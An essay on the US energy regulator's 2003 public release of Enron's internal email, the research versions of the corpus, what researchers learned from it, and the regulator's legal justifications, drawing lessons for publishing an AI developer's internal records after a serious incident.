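# Publishing a company's internal emails after a scandal: the Enron release and what it means for AI developers

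## How Enron's internal email became public

On 26 March 2003 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets and interstate gas pipelines, put a very large collection of the energy company Enron's internal email on the web, where anyone could read and copy it. Researchers still use that email, and its release is the obvious precedent for anyone deciding whether to publish an AI developer's internal messages in the same way after a serious incident. People outside the developer will want to know what staff knew and when, and much of the answer will be in the email, chat messages and memos that staff wrote for one another.

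### Enron and the western energy crisis

Enron was a Houston company that traded natural gas and electricity. It had more than $49 billion in total assets for 2001, and *Fortune* ranked it seventh among American corporations by revenue in 2000, according to *Enron*, a chronology for the US Congress (Anderson, 2002). It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after its accounting fraud came to light. Its email became public because of a different scandal, over the price of electricity in California.

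In the late 1990s California broke up its monopoly utilities and created markets for wholesale power. No other state had tried this. According to FERC's *Addressing the 2000–2001 Western Energy Crisis* (2005), state officials and industry negotiated the design, the legislature adopted it, and FERC, which later investigated the market, approved it.

The system worked well at first, but in the spring of 2000 supplies ran short and wholesale prices rose. Over the following year, California had rolling blackouts and its utilities paid ruinous prices for power. *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (2022), a history that relies heavily on the company's phone calls and email, describes how traders at Enron's West Power division in Oregon made the crisis worse by filing false supply and demand figures, holding back available power and scheduling electricity they did not have. In one scheme, they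 deliberately overloaded part of the grid and then collected payments for relieving the congestion. Three of the division's most senior traders, Timothy Belden, John Forney and Jeffery Richter, later pleaded guilty in wire fraud cases.

Enron was only one cause of the crisis. FERC's staff found clear evidence of manipulation but concluded that it worked largely because power was already scarce and the market rules were poor (FERC, *Commission Readies Tough Action Based on Staff Report Citing Market Manipulation*, 2003).

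### What FERC gathered

On 13 February 2002, ten weeks after the bankruptcy, FERC told its staff to find out whether anyone had manipulated short-term electricity or gas prices in the West. It opened docket PA02-2-000. A docket is the numbered case file in which an agency or court keeps everything people submit in a matter.

FERC asked every gas and electricity company under its authority that took part in the Western markets for information. At least 200 entities sent some, and most of them asked for confidential treatment, according to FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003). Some companies handed over material voluntarily, but FERC could also issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. A federal subpoena brought to light the recordings of calls on Enron's trading floor. A contractor working for Aspen Systems, the firm FERC had hired to handle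 the data, copied Enron's email at the company's Houston headquarters in May 2002.

By the end, the docket held more than 2 terabytes of electronic records, which FERC equated to 1.5 million floppy disks or 3,341 compact disks. Email made up only a small part of this, though people sometimes mistake the total for the size of the Enron email. *FERC Enron Email Dataset*, a page from EnronData, a project that catalogues the different versions, puts the email at more than 100 gigabytes. Enron's trading databases alone came to about 1.2 terabytes, according to estimates in FERC's *Enron's Energy Trading Business Process and Databases*.

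FERC had already released some of Enron's internal papers on 6 May 2002. According to a timeline by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, they revealed that Enron's traders had created false congestion on California's transmission grid. Those papers directly concerned the investigation. FERC's release the following year was much broader because it included whole mailboxes.

### The release of March 2003

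On 5 March 2003 FERC gave notice that it intended to publish everything in the docket except documents from other federal agencies, along with evidence from several related cases about power prices in California and the Pacific Northwest. It allowed a week for comments. Eighteen companies and organisations replied, but Enron did not, as FERC (2003) pointed out in a later notice. On 21 March FERC ordered the release, reasoning that the public should be able to see the evidence behind its decisions. On 26 March, the day it published its staff's final report, it announced that the material would go on its website at 5 p.m. *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron* (Hemminger, 2005) calls this "an unusual move".

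FERC did not redact Enron's email before posting it, although the copy that most people download today comes with a note about a "redaction effort". The commissioners considered redaction but decided against it because preparing redacted versions would be "immensely time-consuming" and would delay the release. Instead, they let companies that had given FERC personnel records containing information such as social security numbers submit redacted copies, provided that the information was unrelated to the investigation and could cause someone serious harm. The order came out on a Friday with a deadline of the following Monday, and one company supplied details.

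On the Wednesday, FERC put everything else online, apart from a few groups of documents such as those that a federal prosecutor in Texas had asked it to withhold. Personal data was removed from the email later, after Enron and its employees complained.

The emails became public through FERC's release in 2003, not through the criminal courts. A *New York Times* article of March 2011, reposted as e-Court's *Cheaper Software*, wrongly described them as coming "from the prosecution of Enron". Prosecutors did put individual Enron emails in evidence, but separately, at the 2006 trial of Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, both former chief executives of Enron. Department of Justice's *Government Exhibits Admitted Into Evidence April 27, 2006* (2006) lists one from October 2001 among board papers, press reports and a presentation to banks. The one prosecutor who wrote to FERC in 2003 was trying to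 keep documents out of the release.

In a criminal trial, each side picks the items that help to prove or rebut a charge, and may need only a few hundred messages. FERC released more because it was gathering evidence on an entire market and then published what it had gathered. It had collected the email to investigate power prices, not the accounting fraud that brought Enron down or how the company worked. The form in which an AI developer's messages reached the public would likewise depend on who had gathered them and why.

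### The copies that researchers use

FERC's own copy was public but hard to use. The contractor offered it through a litigation database, as page images and delimited records that no ordinary email program could open, and few people at the time could have downloaded 100 gigabytes. Research grew quickly after other people bought the data, repaired it and gave it away. The result is called the Enron corpus (a corpus is a body of text assembled for study), though the name covers several collections of quite different sizes.

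The best-known copy of the emails began with Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, who bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013). In the *New York Times* article, the buyer at that price is Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Both accounts may be right, since members of the public could order copies for a fee. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International were then working on CALO, a US defence-funded project to build a software assistant that learns, and needed real office email to test it on.

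The files were in poor shape. Melinda Gervasio and others at SRI repaired them, and William Cohen at Carnegie Mellon put the result online. The Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) quotes Cohen's description, which gives about half a million messages from about 150 users, mostly senior management. Lawyers would call these users custodians, meaning the employees whose mailboxes the messages come from. Everyone else at Enron appears in the corpus only through mail that one of these users kept.

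The repairs also changed the messages. Cohen's version has no attachments and lacks some messages that affected employees asked to have deleted. The team also replaced invalid addresses with made-up ones ending in enron.com. EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset* adds that the messages carry new identification numbers and standardised dates, and that some of their headers (the technical lines that accompany an email) are missing. A researcher training a program to sort mail into folders can tolerate these changes. They are a bigger problem for anyone trying to establish what a particular manager had read by a particular day, because the important information may be in a missing spreadsheet.

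A larger version keeps the attachments. EDRM, a standards group for the lawyers and software firms that search electronic records for lawsuits, published it with the company ZL Technologies in November 2010. EDRM (2010) counted 1,227,255 emails and 493,384 attachments from 151 custodians. Together these total about 1.72 million, which is probably the source of the 1.7 million "messages" cited in some descriptions. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* explains that EDRM later withdrew this version because personal data remained in it. A recent derivative, Hugging Face's *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, leaves out about a thousand of the messages and some 39,000 of the attachments, mainly to protect privacy.

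Two papers on "the Enron email" may describe collections that differ sixfold in size. Waterman (2006), in an MIT thesis on searching company email, compared several of these collections. The table uses that comparison and the publishers' own figures.

| Version | Messages | Custodians | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's online database, as Waterman saw it in 2006 | 1,368,775 | 158 | Has attachments; FERC had already removed some documents |
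| EDRM, version 2 | 1,227,255 | 151 | Has attachments; comes with or without duplicates |
| Carnegie Mellon, raw | 619,446 | 158 | Includes folders that software generated |
| CALO, from Cohen's site | 517,431 | 150 or 151 | No attachments; repaired addresses and dates |
| University of Southern California | 252,759 | 151 | CALO without duplicates and error messages |
| Carnegie Mellon, cleaned | 200,399 | 158 | Leaves out the software-generated folders |

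Duplicates account for most of the spread. Many Enron mailboxes had folders, such as "all_documents" and "discussion_threads", that the mail software created and the users apparently never touched. "All_documents" in particular held second copies of messages that were already in the person's other folders. A message to several custodians could also appear in each of their mailboxes. Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang wanted to study how people file their mail, so they removed the automatic folders, which would have misled them. This cut the number of messages from 619,446 to 200,399, but much repetition remained. Their paper, *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, reports 1,124 virtually identical messages in Kenneth Lay's deleted items, all demanding that he give away the proceeds of selling Enron stock.

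Whether to remove duplicate emails depends on what the collection is used for. Waterman searched for the word "blonde", expecting mostly jokes, and found 309 emails in FERC's database and 112 in a copy of the CALO version at Berkeley, roughly the drop one would expect given the collections' overall sizes. But a company that wants to know how far an offensive joke spread needs every copy, and Waterman argues that cleaning a collection can hide this kind of information from the people responsible for compliance.

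Some smaller discrepancies come from misspelled names or from counting other documents along with emails. The CALO team found that eight of FERC's 158 custodians were duplicates with misspelled names, which leaves 150, while other groups arrived at 149 or 161. For the original release, *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007) gives 1.5 million emails, and MIT Technology Review gives more than 1.6 million. Waterman found the higher figure in a 2003 newspaper report that had counted "emails and other documents" together. The lower figure looks closer, because FERC had taken down about 141,000 emails before Waterman looked, and adding them to the 1,368,775 still online makes about 1.51 million. The *New York Times* figure of more than five million messages matches no known version.

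FERC's online copy has since gone offline. MuckRock's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing* reported in January 2019 that the contractor's site for the email, scanned documents and transcripts had been down since at least August 2013. The contractor told MuckRock that FERC was reviewing the data and that it might not become available again. But nobody could recall the copies people had already made, and in January 2019 the Library of Congress downloaded Cohen's version for its own collection.

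## What researchers learned from the Enron email

People have worked with the surviving copies for more than twenty years, long enough to check what the release was good for. A release like this can be useful in three separate ways. Programmers can build and test software on real messages. Social scientists can see how people in a large organisation write to one another. The public may learn what people at the company did wrong and who knew about it.

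Most of the research on Enron's email is about software rather than the company's wrongdoing. EnronData's *Research*, a list of papers that stops around 2008, has sixteen studies and a few background items. The studies come under headings such as classification, threading and information retrieval. Two are under social networks, and none is about power trading in California. The list is incomplete, but it gives a fair idea of who wanted the data. William Cohen, who put the best-known version online, told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that about 30 papers a year had cited the original paper on the corpus since 2010. He compared the work to studying yeast, which biologists use because they already understand it well.

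### Software for sorting and searching

Before 2003, most researchers who wrote programs for handling email tested them on their own mail. In *The Enron Corpus*, a second paper from 2004, Klimt and Yang pointed out that these collections came from one to five people. People file their mail in very different ways, so a program that works for one researcher may fail for everybody else.

Klimt and Yang tried to predict how each of Enron's 158 mailbox owners had filed their messages into folders. They sorted each person's mail by date, trained a program on the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The program was a support vector machine, a standard method that uses labelled examples to learn to separate categories. They tried using the sender, subject line, body and recipients separately, then all four together, and finally a weighted combination of the four separate results.

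The body was the most useful field, though not significantly better than the sender. The recipients were the least useful, since most of the mail a person receives carries the same address. Weighting the fields and combining them worked better than lumping them together. It was harder to predict where people with many folders would file their mail, but the number of messages made little difference.

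Klimt and Yang then repeated the test on 8,263 messages from five people at a Carnegie Mellon institute and got similar results. They concluded that the Enron mail was representative of ordinary users' email. Five people from one institute are weak evidence for that conclusion, but the Enron mail was still a far better test than anything researchers had before.

Researchers also used the Enron email to test ways of finding documents for lawsuits. In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that match the other side's requests, which can mean searching millions of messages. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested alternatives to having a person read every message, which many lawyers assumed was the safest method. In 2009 its organisers wrote a mock lawsuit with seven requests and gave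 the competing teams 836,165 Enron emails and attachments to search.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used the results to compare computer-assisted searching with manual review. They reported two main measures. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it picks out that really are relevant. A search can score well on one and terribly on the other, so they also combined them into a single figure called F1:

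F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 40% recall and 60% precision, for example, F1 is 48%.

Gordon Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo handled four of the requests. The team first ran ordinary searches and judged about 12,500 documents, spending 22 seconds on each. They used these judgments to train a program that was originally a spam filter. The program scored the other documents by how likely they were to be relevant, and the team worked down from the top of the list, spending about three seconds on each. Finally, they estimated how common relevant documents were at each score and chose where to stop. The four requests took 118 hours. A San Francisco company called H5 handled a fifth request by writing large numbers of very narrow search queries.

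For the manual review, law students and professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal any judgment, and a senior lawyer made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack then estimated how the reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection.

| What the request was about | Computer-assisted recall | Computer-assisted precision | Manual recall | Manual precision |
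|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under the accounting rule FAS 140 | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Whether Enron would meet its financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Shredding, deleting or keeping documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Fantasy football and betting on football | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

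The computer-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Their big advantage was in precision. On the prepay deals, about 95% of the documents the law students would have marked as relevant were irrelevant. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, but it was very large on two topics. The professional reviewers would have found only a quarter of the documents about financial forecasts and just over a third of those about shredding. On football, which is easy to recognise, the two methods did equally well.

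Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two topics, shredding and football. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes, 31% to be misreadings of the instructions, and only 4% to be open to argument. In one plain mistake, the reviewers missed a document from January 2002 in which an employee wrote that he or she would be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

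The comparison has some weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because they expected those two to make the best case for computers, and one of them was Cormack's. Everyone involved may also have known the Enron story already. Still, the results show that a good computer-assisted search can beat having people read every document. This matters for searching an AI developer's archive, because even careful readers may miss most of the important messages.

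The attachments were valuable too, because companies rarely let outsiders see their spreadsheets, which may contain pricing models or embarrassing mistakes. For *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (2014), Hermans and Murphy-Hill used a version of the email that still had its attachments. They found 51,572 Excel files, of which 16,189 were unique and 15,770 were readable. The collection that most researchers had used until then held about 4,500 spreadsheets, mainly from web searches. The Enron spreadsheets were much more complicated. Those with formulas had an average of 2,223 each, compared with 372 in the older collection.

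Of the 9,120 Enron spreadsheets with formulas, 2,205 (24%) displayed at least one Excel error, such as an attempt to divide by zero. More than half of the distinct faulty formulas had other cells relying on them. One calculation ran through a chain of 1,205 cells. Excel cannot flag a formula that runs but calculates the wrong thing, so the 24% does not measure how many spreadsheets gave wrong answers. Hermans and Murphy-Hill could not look for those mistakes because they did not know what each spreadsheet's author had intended. Even so, software engineers had never had such a large set of real business spreadsheets to study, and anyone who used the version of the emails without attachments would have missed it.

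Email from a law-abiding company would have served all of this work just as well, if one had been willing to publish it. An AI developer's messages would probably be useful in the same way, for instance to people building software that searches workplace chat. But that is a reason for companies in general to share data at any time, so it does little to justify publishing one particular company's messages after an incident.

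### Who wrote to whom

Researchers can learn something about an organisation from who emails whom, without reading the messages. In *Communication networks from the Enron email corpus*, Diesner, Frantz and Carley (2005) mapped these links at Enron and looked at how they changed as the company fell apart. During the crisis, employees wrote to a wider range of colleagues, including people they had not been in contact with before, and bypassed the formal chain of command.

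Two other researchers, Collingsworth and Menezes, counted cliques, groups in which every member has had direct email contact with every other member. According to Discover magazine, the number of active cliques jumped from 100 to almost 800 around a month before Enron collapsed in December 2001. That seems like a remarkable warning sign, but a small example helps show how the count behaves.

A month of email between four imaginary employees, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, can be drawn as a network using only the sender, recipients and date of each message. A line joins any two people who have written to each other. If Ana, Ben and Carla have all exchanged email with one another, and Dev has exchanged email only with Carla, the network has four lines. If a clique needs at least three people, Ana, Ben and Carla form the only one.

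The next month, Dev also exchanges messages with Ana and Ben. This adds two lines, for a total of six, and everyone is now directly connected to everyone else. The four people form four groups of three and one group of four, so the number of cliques rises from one to five. But if the researcher counts only groups that are not part of a larger one, there is one clique in both months.

The number of cliques can therefore rise much faster than the amount of contact between people. A single conversation in which five people all reply to all creates sixteen cliques of three or more. An eightfold jump at Enron need not mean that eight times as many groups had formed. It could also come partly from how people kept their mail. If staff had deleted more of their older messages than their recent ones, the later months would have more lines for that reason alone.

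The signal also came late for an early warning. It appeared a month before the bankruptcy, in early November 2001, when Enron's losses were already in the news.

Diesner and colleagues also describe the change as communication spreading through the company and reaching new people, while Collingsworth and Menezes describe employees increasingly keeping messages within tight groups and sharing them less with everyone else. Both could be true, since people might make new contacts and then form closed groups with them. But a manager would draw opposite lessons from the two accounts, and one company's email is not enough to show which pattern is typical of a crisis.

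Without a second company to compare with Enron, researchers can compare different parts of Enron itself. In *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks* (2015), Brandy Aven compared corrupt and legitimate projects inside the company. People on the corrupt projects communicated less, and two-way exchanges between them were less common. The longer they stayed on a project, the more they behaved like people on legitimate ones. Science News (2011), reporting on an earlier presentation of the work, described the corrupt pattern as a sparse hub with spokes rather than a dense web.

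This is probably the most interesting finding about Enron as an organisation, but every corrupt project was also smaller than every legitimate one. Aven (2018), in *Erratum*, gave 171 members for the largest corrupt project and 264 for the smallest legitimate one, and called them comparable, though the second is more than 50% larger. People on smaller projects have fewer colleagues to write to, and any comparison has to allow for that. The study also started from projects that Aven could already label as corrupt. An investigator with only the email would have to start from a sparse pattern and infer possible corruption, and plenty of innocent projects may have sparse patterns too.

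*Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024) covers the period before and after the crisis and reports that the mood of the emails gave no insight into the company's financial health. This result is useful because an outsider might well expect people at a failing company to sound worried.

Styler (2011), in *The EnronSent Corpus*, describes a version of the email made for linguists. It contains 13.8 million words from 96,107 messages in people's sent folders, with as much automatically generated text as possible removed. It leaves out who sent and received each message, because people studying language patterns do not need that information. Collingsworth and Menezes, by contrast, used the names and dates and never looked at the contents. For either kind of research, a company could withhold much of what FERC published with very little loss.

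### What the email revealed about the wrongdoing

The public release added least to what people knew about the wrongdoing itself. FERC's staff published their final report on the same day that the mailboxes went online, so outside readers could not have contributed to its conclusions. The email may well have helped the investigators, but they had it before the public did. The internal papers that FERC released in May 2002 had also revealed the false congestion on California's grid ten months before the mailboxes went online.

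Although all of this was available, the historical study *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* relies mainly on transcripts of 380 phone calls. Trading and scheduling power was urgent and required coordination between people in different places, so traders did much of it by phone. Enron recorded the calls to document spoken offers and acceptances. The study uses the email mostly to fill in details and make sense of technical conversations, and it draws only on accounts relevant to the trading office in Portland.

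The historians quote some striking emails. Timothy Belden, who later ran the trading division, told a superior that the traders needed to do more "California gaming". In February 2000 John Forney explained to the staff a new deal with the utility El Paso Electric. Enron would buy power from El Paso in one place and sell it back in another, without El Paso having to move any electricity. Enron was collecting around $45 for relieving congestion, of which it paid El Paso $10, spent about $4 on expenses and kept $31. But the historians also used correspondence that lawyers had filed piece by piece as evidence, so an email in their article may not have come from the mass release.

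Their account is most useful for showing who knew about the trades. In May 1999 Belden offered California 2,900 megawatts over a line that could carry only 15, to see how the system would react. The state's power exchange investigated. Enron's director of regulatory affairs interviewed Belden and encouraged him not to report a similar trade from January, in case the exchange realised that the May trade was not a one-off. Enron settled for $25,000.

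In 2000, after utilities pressed FERC to look into manipulation, Enron's risk management team ran its own investigation. The team uncovered the trading strategies, including their code names, and the company's lawyers let the trading continue. On 12 December the lawyers ordered the traders to stop, but the manipulation resumed a few weeks later.

That is the kind of history people hope to get from a company's internal communications, including when its lawyers knew and what they decided. The historians put it together from phone calls, testimony, legal filings and email, and nothing suggests that half a million emails would have been enough on their own. After the lawyers stepped in, traders encouraged one another to use mobile phones and chat rooms because the company monitored its official phone lines and email, which made the email a worse source when the traders had more to hide.

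There is still a good argument for having the complete mailboxes. FERC had only the most relevant calls transcribed, while the email, as the historians note, was released uncurated. Later readers can use it to check whether the lawyers' exhibits were typical, or to look into something no lawyer cared about at the time. Mailboxes can also help show how a practice grew, which is difficult to see from court decisions because they follow legal issues instead of the order of events. But this benefits only a few patient historians, years later, and it is a smaller benefit than most people would expect from one of the largest releases of company email ever made.

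### How far the evidence goes

Almost all the findings above come from one company. If Enron's employees formed tighter groups in late 2001, people might do the same in any corporate crisis, or the pattern might be particular to Enron. To find out, researchers would need email from similar companies that did not collapse, and those companies have not published any. Nobody can tell from Enron's email alone how often the same pattern would appear at a healthy company.

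The corpus is also a poor guide to what junior staff told one another, because its mailboxes belonged mostly to senior managers. Styler reminds users that most of the people in it probably had nothing to do with the wrongdoing. Because some messages are missing, nobody can use the corpus to prove that a manager never received a warning.

The Enron email is also old. In *Still on Dial-Up*, Craig Ball (2025) argues that companies should stop using it to demonstrate software for legal searches. Ball is a Texas lawyer and digital forensics expert who worked for the plaintiffs in an Enron case and is now general counsel of EDRM, which published the large version with attachments. The email dates from before smartphones, Slack and Teams. People today often send a link to a shared document instead of attaching a file, and they make decisions in chats and video meetings. Software that does well on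 email from 2001 might not handle these well.

Ball seems to be right about software, although he wrongly says that FERC's release had no attachments. The popular Carnegie Mellon version was the one that lacked them. His argument also hardly applies to historical research, because nobody studying the California energy crisis needs modern messages. Ball accepts that the email is still valuable to some researchers.

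He does not expect another release like it. Enron was bankrupt and had no business left to protect, the regulator was willing to publish, and modern privacy laws did not yet exist. As replacements, he suggests artificial collections, government email released under freedom of information laws, anonymised messages from willing companies, or a mixture. He teaches with about 50,000 emails of the political adviser John Podesta, which someone stole and published. He admits that using them is ethically and legally fraught, but they have the modern formats that his students need to learn about.

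People nevertheless keep using Enron's email. Software companies show it to customers because it is free, legal and familiar, which prompted Ball's complaint. The recent version on Hugging Face is partly for testing AI agents, and comes with instructions that let coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code search the mailboxes directly. Here too, the email's value has little to do with what happened at Enron.

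### What an AI developer's messages could answer

AI developers already publish some information about their models. A system card describes a model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. After something goes wrong, an incident report may explain what happened and what the company has changed. Both are finished accounts for outsiders, and they usually give the company's conclusion without the disagreements that came before it.

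Suppose a model causes serious harm, and one of the developer's testers had seen the same behavior before release. The system card might include the test result, but it probably wouldn't include when the tester first reported the problem, who read the report, or whether the person who approved the release had read it. Internal communications could show all of this, as well as whether anyone proposed a delay, what reasons others gave for going ahead, and whether the company's public statements matched what its staff believed at the time.

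Vincent Kaminski, Enron's managing director for research, repeatedly warned about its practices, according to MIT Technology Review. For an AI developer, too, the important question may be what happened after somebody gave a warning. A system card could read the same whether a manager investigated and found good reasons to think the risk was small, or agreed with the warning and released the model anyway.

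To find out, an investigator would need records from everyone who took part in the decision, including the junior staff who ran the tests. Those records would have to include email, chat messages, meeting notes and attached test results. If AI agents ran some of the tests, the investigator would also need transcripts of what each agent did. A collection like the most popular version of the Enron corpus, with email from mostly senior people and no attachments, could easily miss the message that explains the decision.

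## How the energy regulator justified publishing the records

Only two of the eighteen companies and organisations that wrote to FERC in March 2003 fully supported the release. One of them, the Northern California Power Agency, complained that secrecy had created "an atmosphere of suspicion and misinformation". Most of the others objected to at least part of the plan. The commissioners rejected nearly all of the objections in their order of 21 March.

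An AI developer's lawyers would probably raise many of the same objections. Some of FERC's answers would apply to any company, but others depended on the circumstances of the Enron case.

### The power to publish

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. FERC had six FOIA requests pending, but none covered as much as it planned to publish. It was acting on its own initiative, so it needed separate legal authority.

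The commissioners relied on the Federal Power Act, the main law under which FERC regulates wholesale electricity. One clause, 16 U.S.C. § 797(d), allows FERC to "make public from time to time the information secured hereunder" and to publish its reports and investigations in whatever form best suits the public. This wording is broader than the Federal Trade Commission's statute, which, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 46*, lets that agency publish only "such portions" of its information "as are in the public interest".

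The word "hereunder" is a possible weak point. The commissioners replaced it with "[under the Federal Power Act]" when they quoted the clause, but in the full text on FindLaw, the clause is in a section mostly about water power, dams and licences to build them. A company could argue that "hereunder" means only information gathered under that section, which would not include an electricity trader's email. FERC also cited a related clause, but that one covers the publication of "reports and decisions" and does not mention the evidence behind them (govinfo, *Publication and sale of reports*). The commissioners recorded no objection on this point, though much of their reasoning depended on having a statute that let them publish.

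### Commercial secrets

Merrill Lynch, Portland General Electric and Southern California Gas argued that some records were commercially sensitive. Others worried about contracts still in force, or asked FERC to publish only material about Western electricity in 2000 and 2001.

FERC replied that the public's interest in understanding its decisions was "an extraordinary set of circumstances" that outweighed these concerns. It also refused to limit the release by place or date. The commissioners argued that FERC's staff had needed to look beyond the West to understand the Western markets, so the public should be able to see that material too.

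Three companies cited FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. FERC answered, in line with well-established law, that the exemption allows an agency to withhold such information but does not require it to. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that Congress had not meant the exemptions to be "mandatory bars to disclosure", according to *Reverse FOIA*, part of the Department of Justice's guide to the act.

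That answer was not enough by itself, because the Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, forbids federal employees to disclose business information without legal authorisation. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC had held that the act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4* explains that an agency free to withhold a trade secret under FOIA therefore had to withhold it, unless another statute or a regulation allowed publication. FERC met this requirement by citing its power to publish under § 797(d), without which the public interest, however strong, would not have been enough.

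In 2019 the Supreme Court broadened the meaning of "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, so companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. Records now qualify for Exemption 4 more easily, and the Department of Justice notes that the exemption and the Trade Secrets Act may no longer cover exactly the same information. But an agency with a clear power to publish could still use FERC's argument.

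### The software that UBS had licensed

The bank UBS had the most specific commercial objection. It had licensed trading technology from Enron and believed that Enron might also have given copies to FERC. UBS argued that if FERC put this material online, competitors could use the source code and system diagrams for trading software, as well as pricing models and databases.

FERC gave UBS the same legal answer as the others. It added that the licence acknowledged that government agencies might require some of the information, and that FERC had let UBS sell power at market rates on the condition that it gave investigators everything they asked for. The commissioners said UBS should therefore have known that FERC might not keep the material confidential.

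This reasoning is not very convincing, because a bank can accept that a regulator may inspect its source code without accepting that its competitors may download it. The commissioners also did not discuss whether anyone needed the source code to understand what had happened to power prices. When FERC took down Enron's email in April to consider complaints about personal data and security, it said it had "already considered and denied" requests to remove trade secrets.

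The case also shows a problem with the way FERC asked for objections. It invited comments from the companies that had submitted records, and said that none of them had the right to object to the release of another's. But UBS was worried about files that Enron had submitted. UBS knew enough to comment in time, but others whose information was in Enron's files found out too late. For example, a consulting firm had given Enron information with security implications, which Enron passed on to FERC. The firm contacted FERC after the release, and FERC then removed the information.

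Two pipeline businesses partly owned by Enron, Citrus and Northern Border Partners, also complained. In its *Order on Rehearing and on Motion on Disclosure of Information* (November 2003), FERC accepted that the two might not have received proper notice and gave them a week to comment. An AI developer's messages would probably contain information from customers, contractors and outside testers, who would also need a chance to object, even though the developer would hand over the files.

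### Lawyers' advice

Dynegy, El Paso Electric and Aquila objected to the release of legally privileged documents. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and a related rule protects work product, the material lawyers prepare for litigation. Aquila argued that it had shared its documents only with FERC and had kept its right to withhold them from everyone else. It also warned that publication would discourage companies from hiring lawyers to investigate possible wrongdoing.

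FERC answered that a company loses attorney–client privilege when it shows a communication to a third party, in this case FERC. The commissioners also cited a FERC regulation that lets the agency rule on claims of privilege and release documents when its work requires. In any case, they said, the public's need for the evidence outweighed the privileges, and companies had plenty of other reasons to look into wrongdoing.

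The argument about losing privilege is not specific to Enron, so another agency could use it against an AI developer. But the 1981 court ruling that FERC quoted was about "voluntary disclosure", and it is less clear that a company gives up its privilege when an agency forces it to hand over documents. The commissioners also did not respond separately to Aquila's point that work-product protection is broader.

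Not all courts have agreed with FERC's view either. In 1996 a federal court in Missouri ruled on analyses of planned job cuts that McDonnell Douglas had prepared at its lawyers' request and given to a federal agency. According to the Department of Justice, the court held that the company had made "only a limited waiver" and had kept its privilege. A developer that gives a regulator its lawyers' review of an incident could therefore argue that the review should stay private, but it might lose.

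### Employees' privacy

Reliant, Dynegy and Duke Energy asked FERC to protect personal information about employees, including private conversations on tapes of trading calls. Exemption 6 of FOIA allows an agency to withhold information when releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy. FERC acknowledged the exemption but said it could still publish if the public's interest was more important than privacy.

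FERC's commissioners pointed out that it was often hard to tell who was speaking on the tapes, and that investigators had collected the recordings because they revealed trading activity. They called it "unfortunate" that traders had also had personal conversations on those calls, but said this was no reason to keep the full record from the public. Personnel files could also contain evidence, since in some performance appraisals employees had highlighted the trading strategies they had worked on. FERC said it would usually protect such files, but that "the current extraordinary situation calls for unusual action".

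This reasoning is fairly strong for a trader's phone call or an appraisal that describes a trading scheme, but much weaker for a whole mailbox, which may include an employee's messages about a divorce or an illness, unrelated to electricity. FERC's argument that investigators had a good reason to collect the records does not do much to justify publishing such messages, because investigators could have had a good reason to copy a mailbox without needing every message in it.

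The commissioners may not have thought much about releasing the emails. The word "email" does not appear in the order, although the emails became the best-known part of the release. The companies that commented were mainly worried about their own records.

Publishing the records also carried a legal risk. In *AFL-CIO v. FEC* (2001), a federal court reviewed the Federal Election Commission's plan to put an investigation file in its public reading room. According to the Department of Justice, the court ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully by refusing to protect the identities of people named in the file. The court relied on Exemption 7(C), which protects personal privacy in law enforcement records. An appeals court later upheld the result on other grounds. FERC's commissioners quoted other parts of Exemption 7 but did not discuss 7(C).

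FERC changed its tone after Enron and its employees complained and the agency's staff reviewed the disputed emails. Its *Order on Rehearing* (2004) states that releasing personal information such as social security and home telephone numbers "would serve no public interest".

### Whether companies would keep cooperating

Many companies had given FERC information voluntarily. Aquila argued that they would be less willing to do so again if FERC published it. FERC admitted that this was a real risk and that broad disclosure "could stymie future investigations". It said it was confident that companies would understand the need to balance their rights against the public interest. If they stopped cooperating, it could use its subpoena power.

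This answer would work for any agency that can issue a subpoena, but not for one that relies on AI developers to volunteer their test results or report their own incidents. Even with a subpoena, investigators have to know what to ask for, and a cooperative company may tell them about a document they did not know existed.

FERC gave more weight to cooperation later that year, when a group that included California's attorney general and two large utilities asked it to open records from related investigations. FERC refused, saying that disclosure could make companies less likely to cooperate, and that it needed their cooperation to finish investigations in a reasonable time and negotiate settlements. This was essentially Aquila's argument, which FERC had overridden eight months earlier.

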